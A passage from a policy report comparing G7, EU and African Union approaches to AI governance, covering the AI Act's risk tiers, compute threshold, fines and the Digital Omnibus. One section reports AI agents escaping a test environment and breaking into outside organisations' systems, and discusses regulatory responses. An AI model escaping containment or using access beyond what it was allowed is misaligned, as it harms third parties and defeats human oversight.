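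Version 2.0 deals with some of this by mixing question types and distinguishing developers from deployers, as Bogen and colleagues had recommended four months earlier. They also wanted organisations to disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, who the auditor was, when the audit took place and what it found. Readers could then tell which claims had been tested without the OECD having to carry out inspections. This modest step seems the most useful one still open to the G7 within a voluntary system. For the largest developers, voluntary reporting is also becoming easier to compare directly with legal requirements, because some of them must now give similar information to the European Union's AI Office.

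### The Friends Group and the G7's decisions since 2025

Japan has led the effort to take the Hiroshima Process beyond the G7. The Hiroshima Friends Group began in May 2024 as a voluntary group of countries that support the process's aims. By August 2026 it had 69 member countries plus the European Union, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). Senegal, Peru and the Philippines had joined the previous winter, according to *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026), a report by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A parallel Partners Community of companies and international organisations had 52 members by October.

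The group met in person in Tokyo in February 2025 and again in March 2026, when it prepared a one-year action plan. *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the reporting framework, and a study of how the framework fits with national rules. The OECD would run the workshops with Japan and Thailand. The planned activities are voluntary and mostly consist of training and sharing information. Membership neither obliges a government to make its companies report nor makes those companies eligible to do so. Eligibility depends on the country's ties to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. The group's growth is better evidence of diplomatic support than of changes in what developers do.

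The G7's decisions have mostly extended the voluntary approach. After the 2025 summit, the Canadian government published a toolkit for small businesses that use AI. It lists actions 1, 2 and 10 as especially hard for these businesses to apply. In Paris on 29 May 2026, digital ministers praised the new version of the reporting framework and welcomed plans to bring more developing countries into the Friends Group. When G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June, they promised closer ties on AI and discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

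Ministers turned to more serious dangers on 20 October 2026, when they met online to discuss the security of frontier AI. France issued a chair's statement afterwards. It names cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. Ministers also discussed precautions that developers could take at every stage, including before release. The statement calls for G7 members to coordinate how they understand, identify and share information about risks and incidents.

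Even so, the ministers planned to rely on voluntary cooperation with developers and on existing bodies. Their statement mentions the reporting framework, the OECD's working party on AI governance, standards organisations and the International Network, a group of government institutes that test AI models. A questionnaire that companies answer themselves and update once a year can help governments learn which precautions are normal, but it would be of little use in an emergency that develops over a weekend.

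The statement also raises the option of a dedicated high-level group, partly for severe and fast-moving events. Responsibility in the G7 is now split among four groups that deal with digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and foreign affairs. The ministers did not decide to create the high-level group. If France does not settle the matter by the end of the year, the decision will pass to the American presidency.

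## The European Union's case: binding law with fines

The G7's questionnaire is voluntary, and a company that ignores it loses, at most, a place on a list. The European Union's case for a law begins with the people affected by AI systems, who cannot opt out. When software rejects someone for a job or a welfare payment, that person usually has no contract with the developer and may never learn that anyone used AI. The European Commission argues that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to prove, and that older laws protect them only in part. A company's reputation is unlikely to suffer for harm that its victims cannot see. The EU therefore places duties on companies before they sell a system, and lets regulators inspect their files and impose fines.

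The EU also wanted to avoid 27 different laws. A Portuguese company selling exam-marking software across the Union would have had to study each country's rules, and might have decided to sell only in Portugal. Under a single regulation it can prepare one set of documents. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's treaty power to harmonise national laws for the common market. Like EU law on toys or lifts, it requires manufacturers to check a product before selling it and lets authorities order a dangerous one off the market.

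The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that offers an AI system or a general-purpose AI model in the Union, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign companies if people in the Union use their systems' output. A provider is roughly the developer, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The law excludes military and national security uses and most research before a product reaches the market.

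### Four tiers of risk

The AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for.

| Tier | Example | Main demand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Software that infers employees' emotions at work | Do not sell or use it | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk | Software that sorts job applications | Control the risks, document the system and keep a person in charge | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency | A customer service chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
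| Everything else | A spam filter | Almost nothing new | – |

The prohibited tier includes social scoring and the scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. Most of the bans apply to uses rather than techniques. For example, an employer may not use software to read its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use similar software on its customers if it meets the requirements of the high-risk tier. Police may not normally use live facial recognition to identify people in public, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person.

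A system can fall into the high-risk tier because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a surgical robot, or because it has one of the uses listed in an annex to the law, which include hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and border control. A provider can argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a minor preparatory task, but the provider must then write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

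The developer of software that sorts job applications must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, train the system on data that meets quality criteria, and make it keep logs. It must also write technical documentation and design the software to be appropriately accurate and secure, and so that a person can oversee and overrule it. The employer that buys the software must, among other duties, assign competent staff to supervise it.

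The developer of a hiring tool checks its own work against these requirements before the sale, and no outside body has to take part. This differs from the G7's self-reporting because an authority can later demand the file, and a false or empty one can lead to a fine.

The transparency tier mostly deals with deception. Besides the rule on chatbots, it requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect its origin, and it requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them. For systems outside these tiers, providers and deployers need only take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

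### General-purpose AI models and the compute threshold

Sorting AI by use leaves no obvious category for a model with thousands of uses. Marcelin (2026), in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations.

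All providers of these models must document certain information and give it to authorities and to the companies that build on the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

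Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, and assess and reduce the large-scale risks it could create. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its servers against intruders.

Legislators needed a way to decide which models belong in this group, and chose the amount of computation used in training. Article 51 presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total with a simple rule:

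operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

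6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

That model exceeds the threshold by 80%. Trained on the same text, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, and one with roughly 111 billion would reach it. The rule is approximate. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it counts only the active ones.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the law but left the threshold in Article 51 unchanged. The Commission can still change the threshold through a delegated act, a secondary rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

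Computation is a useful test because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is a crude measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models with fewer operations, and they can also train a small model on the output of a much larger one. An ordinary model of 2026, on the other hand, may be well over the threshold but pose little unusual risk. Under the law, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception.

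### The EU Code of Practice

The duties for general-purpose AI models are short and general, which can leave providers unsure how much testing is enough. The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives detailed guidance in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. Signatories write down in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and give the AI Office a report on each model before its release. They must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

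Signing is voluntary but the underlying law is not. Providers that do not sign "need to demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, offered companies "a clear, collaborative route to compliance" if they joined, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. (IAPP is an association of privacy and AI governance professionals.)

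Euronews (2025) reported in August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It lists xAI separately because the company signed only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed reported that xAI criticized the rest of the code for "overreach" and that no Chinese company was on the list at that time.

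Meta refused to sign any part of the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the document created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025). The objection has some force in principle, because if officials treat a voluntary text as the normal way to comply, companies that stay out may feel pressure to follow rules that no parliament voted on.

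The code has less legal weight than Kaplan's complaint suggests. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the passages that explain its purpose, state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A signatory can use the code to help show that it complies with the law, but the AI Office can still find a breach. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through an implementing act. Meta can therefore still comply with the AI Act in its own way, but it has to work out and defend its approach by itself.

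### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The duties on general-purpose AI models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. From 2 August 2026 the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explained shortly before in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has no separate legal status. The AI Office can ask for documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict the sale of a model or order the provider to withdraw the model.

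In a set of answers on enforcement, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers, including fines, for cases in which dialogue is not enough. This is a reasonable way to supervise a technology that the companies understand better than the regulator does, but the dialogues are mostly private, so outsiders will find it hard to judge the early record.

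The Digital Omnibus on AI made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model. ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, is an example. A national authority still supervises a small firm's hiring tool built on an unrelated company's model. The AI Office also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines, while the European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI that EU institutions use.

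The AI Office can enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms when it inspects systems under its supervision. A company may offer commitments to end a case, and the AI Office can make them binding. Before finding a breach, the AI Office must show the company its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

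The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter because much of what happens inside an AI company never appears in its published reports.

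On 14 October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says officials sent the requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

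Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026; Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. On a plain reading, that protects a company whose unreleased model misbehaves during a test. Under the same paragraph, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company seems to have intended to test its agents on strangers' computers.

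The Commission probably has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If a company already sells models with systemic risk, its failure to contain related models in its own laboratory could show that its risk assessment was poor. A court might still decide that the general exclusion takes precedence. OpenAI may also have another defence because it disclosed its incident in July, before the enforcement powers began.

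Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The requests already go further than the OECD's checks under the Hiroshima reporting framework, but they are not yet evidence that the AI Office can win a contested case.

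The AI Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose AI models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus on AI promises "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but names no sum.

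### What a breach can cost

The AI Act sets each maximum fine as a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The highest is €35 million or 7%, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. For providers of general-purpose AI models, the maximum is €15 million or 3% (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, these maximums would be €1.4 billion and €600 million.

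| Breach | Legal maximum | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or using a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 billion |
| Breaking the high-risk or transparency rules | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
| Breaking the rules on general-purpose AI models | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
| Misleading an authority about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million |

The fixed sums in the first three rows matter only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 7% of that is €35 million and 3% is €15 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures instead. A business with €10 million in turnover could pay at most €700,000 for using a prohibited system.

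The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company until it cooperates, for instance by admitting inspectors. For companies whose AI systems it supervises, the limit is 5% of average daily turnover. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion averages about €55 million a day, so each day of delay could cost it up to about €2.7 million.

These are maximum fines, and an authority must keep each fine proportionate to the breach. A large developer might treat a fine as a business expense, so it may worry more about an order to withdraw a model, which would cut it off from a market of some 450 million people.

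### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025, less than nine months before the main high-risk rules were due to apply, the Commission proposed postponing them. Parliament and the Council had hoped to agree by late April 2026 but could not settle how the AI Act should fit with older product safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Sources give different dates for the law's adoption. Marcelin's briefing gives 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, which publishes EU laws, records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms the June vote. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. The Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties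 would have started.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The dates for the eight original bans and the duties on general-purpose AI models did not change, and the AI Office received its powers over those models on schedule. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) therefore warns companies against treating the omnibus as a broad pause.

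Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026. In January 2026, the Commission had opened an investigation into X over such images from the Grok chatbot under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

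The wording of the new ban shows how hard it is to make such rules precise. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system for the purpose of making such images. A provider also breaks it by lacking "reasonable and adequate" safeguards when a user could foreseeably and repeatedly make the images without much technical skill. A general image generator with good filters therefore stays legal even if somebody gets around the filters once. An authority or court will still have to decide which safeguards are adequate.

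Other amendments eased the law's requirements. Companies must still support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Some relief for small firms now extends to slightly larger ones. AI in machinery will fall mainly under machinery law, and the Commission must add matching safety requirements to that law by August 2028. The Commission can also lift particular duties for high-risk AI where another product law already gives the same protection.

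### The missing standards

The official reason for the delay was that companies had no harmonised standards to follow. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. The AI Act might require "appropriate" accuracy, for example, while a standard explains how to measure accuracy and what to record. A company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless they can show otherwise.

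The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Marcelin reports that the first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, and points providers to the EU Code of Practice instead.

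Abbott and colleagues distinguish between a rule's obligation and its precision. The AI Act is high on obligation, but its high-risk chapter relies for much of its precision on documents that mostly do not exist yet. A large company can hire lawyers to guess what "appropriate" will mean, while a firm of ten people may drop the product. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities meant to supervise the rules. This weakens the argument about preventing 27 different laws, because a single text can still produce uneven results if only some national authorities are ready.

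### Too heavy, or already in retreat

Some critics object to the duties themselves. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) accuses the EU of overregulation and of demanding too much from high-risk systems. She calls the changes in the Digital Omnibus on AI "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time. A company that considered the high-risk duties too expensive in 2026 will face largely the same duties in December 2027.

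The Commission's first reply is that most AI systems pose little or no risk and face few or no duties under the law. In the recitals of the Omnibus, however, the EU concedes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", which it attributes to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. Raposo and the Commission therefore disagree about whether the burden comes from the duties themselves or from these delays, and the next two years should provide some evidence. The Commission will have been largely right if the standards arrive and ordinary software firms can follow them at modest cost, but if firms still withdraw products, the duties are the cause.

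Others see the delay as a retreat from the EU's promise to protect people. The EU took more than three years to write the AI Act and about eight months to postpone its largest part. Someone who applies for a job in 2027 will have less protection than the original law would have provided.

Part of the loss could last well beyond 2027. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the new duties. The delay gives companies 16 more months to bring products to market under this exemption. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Frequent updates may bring many commercial products under the law, but the exemption also gives developers a reason to keep updates small.

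The Commission and the legislators answer that enforcing rules without standards would have raised costs without doing much for safety, and that the level of protection has not changed. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because protection that begins later and exempts more products is lower for the people those products affect. Still, the same law added a ban and gave the AI Office more power, which suggests that governments did not want to abandon regulation.

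The Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules until standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest start date for the listed uses. The legislators rejected this and set fixed dates in the final law. If the remaining standards are still missing by then, the EU will have to enforce the rules without them or postpone them again.

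## The African Union's case: development and capacity first

European legislators wrote the AI Act for a rich market in which companies were already selling AI products and most governments had experienced regulators. Few African governments are in that position, and the African Union's first concern is that people will go without useful AI. A farmer, for example, can lose a harvest because nobody offers a weather forecasting service for her district or in her language. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) therefore counts this "AI divide" among the risks of AI, along with harms from its use, such as bias, surveillance and job losses.

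Power cuts are common in most African countries, according to the strategy, and many organisations rely on generators. About 40% of Africans used the internet in 2023, twice the share in 2015. The continent had 1.8% of the world's large data centres that year, and its data centres met only about a tenth of local demand. Developers lack text and recordings in many African languages, and countries struggle to keep the AI specialists they train.

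If these shortages persist, Africans will mostly use systems that foreign companies trained on foreign data, and will have little influence over how those systems work. The African Union's first guiding principle is "Local First", which means that AI in Africa should address African problems, such as food security and healthcare, and draw on local talent. The principle extends to regulation. Under the strategy, governments should look at foreign laws, including the AI Act, but also consider how much people in their own countries use AI.

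Regulators need capacity as much as companies do. An authority without engineers or computers cannot test a model, whatever powers the law gives it. If a government copies a long foreign law before it has such staff, nobody can check whether companies comply. Building capacity first can therefore help a government regulate AI as well as grow its economy.

The African Union's economic argument has thinner support. The strategy cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and assumes that Africa would get 5% of this, or $110 billion to $220 billion. The strategy also says that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa "is lacking".

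### What the strategy asks for

The African Union's Executive Council, which consists of national ministers, adopted the strategy in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. The strategy has five focus areas and 15 action areas. The table gives one action area and one proposed step for each focus area.

| Focus area | Related action area | One proposed step |
|---|---|---|
| Harness AI's benefits | Use AI in farming, health, education and climate work | Choose research centres to collect examples that work |
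| Build capabilities | Provide datasets and computing power | Create regional pools of data |
| Minimise risks | Adopt technical standards for safety and security | Hold a yearly conference on AI safety |
| Stimulate investment | Speed up public and private investment | Organise two forums on financing by 2030 |
| Foster cooperation | Take a larger part in global AI governance | Agree on common African positions before major events |

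By a rough count, only four of the 15 action areas are mainly about rules or preventing harm: governance, information integrity, ethics, and safety standards. The others deal with adoption, skills, money and partnerships. Many of the steps begin with "promote", "support" or "raise awareness", so a government could claim to have taken them after doing very little, such as holding a workshop.

The strategy defines AI as computer systems that simulate human intelligence to achieve "a set of objectives identified by humans". The OECD's definition also covers implicit objectives. The difference has no legal effect yet because the strategy imposes no duties, but it could matter if African legislators copied one definition and their trading partners used the other.

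### Tiers of governance

The African Union wants what it calls a multi-tiered approach, with work at continental, regional and national level. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, identify five activities in this approach. Governments should first apply and amend existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumers and competition. They should then look for gaps, for example in the approval of AI as a medical device or the protection of people who find work through apps. The other three are writing a national AI strategy, assessing the effects of AI systems, and paying for continuing African-led research.

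Starting with existing law is practical for countries with small legal departments, because a court can apply a consumer law to a misleading chatbot without waiting for an AI statute. But the strategy also recommends independent national institutions that can enforce standards and give people redress, and public registers of AI systems in use. A register would state who each system may affect and how to complain.

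The strategy proposes a regional AI Ethics Board to review applications from research groups that want to develop new, large-scale systems with significant effects on African societies. This is more ambitious than anything in the AI Act, since the European Union mostly does not regulate research until a product reaches the market. However, the strategy does not require research groups to apply, and the African Union could not impose that requirement on private developers without new law.

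### Safety and security

The strategy's section on safety is mostly about security and misuse. It calls for AI systems to be secure against intruders and for operators to find and contain any breach quickly. It then lists three kinds of threat from generative AI: digital ones such as fraud and cyberattacks, political ones such as fake media, and physical ones that arise as companies and armies build AI into infrastructure and weapons. The African Union took this list from a British government paper on frontier AI and added its own concerns, including illegal surveillance and hate speech that leads to violence.

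The G7 asks developers to test whether their models can copy themselves, and the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to consider loss of control. The African Union's strategy contains nothing comparable. It mentions "existential risks" only as a subject of global debates where the African Union Commission should lead Africa's participation. These priorities are reasonable for a continent where few organisations could train a frontier model, but Africans will use such models too, and they depend on tests done elsewhere.

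The planned Annual Conference on AI Safety and Security in Africa would train officials and let governments, companies and international organisations exchange experience. A separate expert group would assess AI's impact on peace and security. The strategy describes the danger that a system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side prepares for it, and the other responds in kind. The African Union's Peace and Security Council took up the subject on 16 April 2026 and adopted a communiqué on AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

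### What the first phase delivered

The first phase of the strategy, covering 2025 and 2026, is meant to set up governance frameworks, help countries write national strategies, raise money and create an advisory board. A review follows in 2027, and the second phase, with the core projects, starts in 2028.

Under the strategy, the African Union Commission was to write a five-year implementation plan. The EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation* describes the Union as already supporting its members through this plan, but the Union does not appear to have published it. The strategy also gives no budget, only a statement that the Union and its members will invest and "work with all partners" to raise the rest of the money.

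National strategies are the clearest result. When the African Union adopted its strategy, it counted six states with a stand-alone national strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. According to Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap*, which indexes AI governance in 54 African states, about 15 had adopted a national AI framework by July 2026 and another 24 were drafting one. If the index is right, the other 15 or so had neither. AlgeriaTech cites an April 2026 count of 16 national strategies.

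The number of national AI strategies in Africa has more than doubled in two years, but the African Union's influence does not explain all of the increase. Mauritius had a strategy in 2018, and governments around the world were writing them by 2024. Akana and King'ori found that several African strategies written before the continental one shared themes with it. Common interests may explain the similarity just as well as the Union's influence does.

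The newer documents also vary in quality. iAfrica reports that South Africa withdrew its draft policy in April 2026 after readers found AI-generated academic and legal references in it. On 5 December the country still had only a framework. Zimbabwe launched a strategy in 2026, but none of the bodies it proposed was operating when iAfrica reported on it. Gabon was still finalising its strategy on 30 November (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*).

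In Africa, AI laws are much rarer than AI strategies. Fully binding law covers 4.68% of the African indicators in a global index of AI governance, and nearly 79.5% have no specific regulation, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns*. Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria recently adopted measures on AI safety, according to the same report.

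### Where binding force could come from

The African Union's Assembly adopted the Malabo Convention in June 2014, but the treaty needed 15 ratifications to enter into force. Mauritania became the fifteenth country to ratify it in May 2023, and the convention took effect on 8 June (DataGuidance (2023)).

The African Union's (2024) official list, dated 8 July, shows 16 ratifications among 55 members. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gave 16 in October 2025. The Youth Democracy Cohort (2026) gives 20, which may reflect newer ratifications, but the official list is the safer source for the states it names. By July 2024, Rwanda had ratified, Nigeria had only signed, and Kenya had done neither. South Africa, Egypt and Morocco had not ratified either. Lawyers Hub says these three countries, Kenya and Nigeria together hold most of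 Africa's data-centre capacity.

Chatham House blames the slow progress partly on the treaty's design. The Malabo Convention combines electronic transactions, personal data and cybersecurity, so a government that agreed with only the data rules had a reason to wait. African countries have mostly passed separate laws on data protection and cybersecurity, with different definitions of cybercrime.

The provision most relevant to AI is the right not to be subject to automated decisions, which Lady Silvia's *Malabo Convention set to enter into effect following 15th ratification* lists among the treaty's rights. It applies when software alone evaluates someone and the decision has legal or other significant effects. The right could protect someone refused credit by a bank's software, but a bank might avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The convention also requires states to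 set up data protection authorities (Digital Watch's *African Union adopts Malabo Convention*). It binds governments, so it usually affects companies only through national law.

The African Union's Data Policy Framework of 2022 adds some detail but, unlike the treaty, is not legally binding. It advises governments on how to protect personal data while letting other data circulate, including across borders, so that African developers have data to train AI on. The Continental AI Strategy calls for a further regional instrument on data transfers, consistent with both the treaty and the framework.

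National data protection laws are the most usable source of binding rules today. Akana and King'ori report that some of these laws restrict automated decisions, and that authorities in Senegal and Morocco have acted against uses of facial recognition. But enforcement is uneven. Yilma and Mutung'u write in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that many countries with such laws have no oversight body or underfund the one they have.

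Lawyers Hub argues that most African countries are too small to control their own computing, data and rules, but that groups of neighbours could do so together through regional blocs. It says the Economic Community of West African States has the continent's only binding regional framework on data. The East African Community's ministers had a draft AI strategy before them in November 2026, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026).

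### Kenya, from strategy to duty

The African Union asked its members for national AI strategies, and Kenya published one for 2025 to 2030, followed by an implementation roadmap. The government plans to lay more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027, build data centres and create datasets for training local models (Williams (2026), in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*). These are promises about the government's own work, and they place no requirements on companies that sell AI in Kenya.

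Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026 would create such duties. Yilma and Mutung'u write that it provides for an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee, and that it sorts systems by risk, as the AI Act does. Before anyone could enforce the bill, it would have to become law, and the government would have to appoint the commissioner and pay for staff.

Until then, Kenyans have to rely mainly on the Data Protection Act of 2019, which sets a fairly precise and enforceable rule for decisions made by software alone. Suppose a lender's app refuses a market trader a loan and no employee looks at her application. Under section 35 of the act, the lender must tell her in writing that software alone made the decision. She can then ask the lender to reconsider it or to make a new decision that does not rely on software alone. If the lender ignores her, she can complain to the Data Commissioner,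 who can order the lender to comply and can fine it.

The act as passed in 2019 sets a small penalty, a fine of at most 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A developer that could owe €600 million under the AI Act would pay at most 5 million shillings for mishandling the trader's application. The trader can also seek compensation for any damage.

Kenya's act also covers only personal data. It does not require a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or to report an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. In September 2026, campaigners were still urging Kenya to ratify the Malabo Convention (Naliaka (2026), in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*). Ratification would strengthen cooperation with other states but would not add either requirement.

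### The Kigali declaration and the 60 billion dollar fund

On 4 April 2025, ministers and officials at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. They promised shared datasets, computing centres for every region of the continent, an "Africa-first" approach when governments buy AI, and national policies in line with the Continental AI Strategy. The declaration is a political commitment with no penalties for breaking it.

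The declaration's text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists as signatories 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic are the only African Union members missing from the list. TechArena (2025) counts 54 signatories including the African Union, while CADE's *The Africa Declaration on AI* gives the number as "over 50 African nations".

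The declaration's best-known promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, with money from governments, companies and charities. It does not specify who will contribute how much, or by when. There seems to be no public figure for the amount raised, so the $60 billion is best read as a target.

The declaration also endorsed an Africa AI Council, to work under a Smart Africa committee co-chaired by the African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Officials missed a first deadline for announcing the council's members and then promised to settle the matter in July 2025. The council's exact structure and authority were still unclear in mid-January 2026, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026).

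Even if fully raised, the $60 billion fund would not cover one year of Africa's shortfall in infrastructure spending, which News Ghana puts at $68 billion to $100 billion a year. About 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity, which data centres need to run.

In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme announced an initiative that aims to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035 (Developing Telecoms (2026)). The United Arab Emirates pledged $1 billion for AI infrastructure and services in Africa, according to Peyton (2025). The Continental AI Strategy says that African governments and companies should provide most of the investment, to keep control of AI on the continent. Foreign pledges can pay for useful equipment, but they make that aim harder to reach.

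### Whether capacity is a reason to wait

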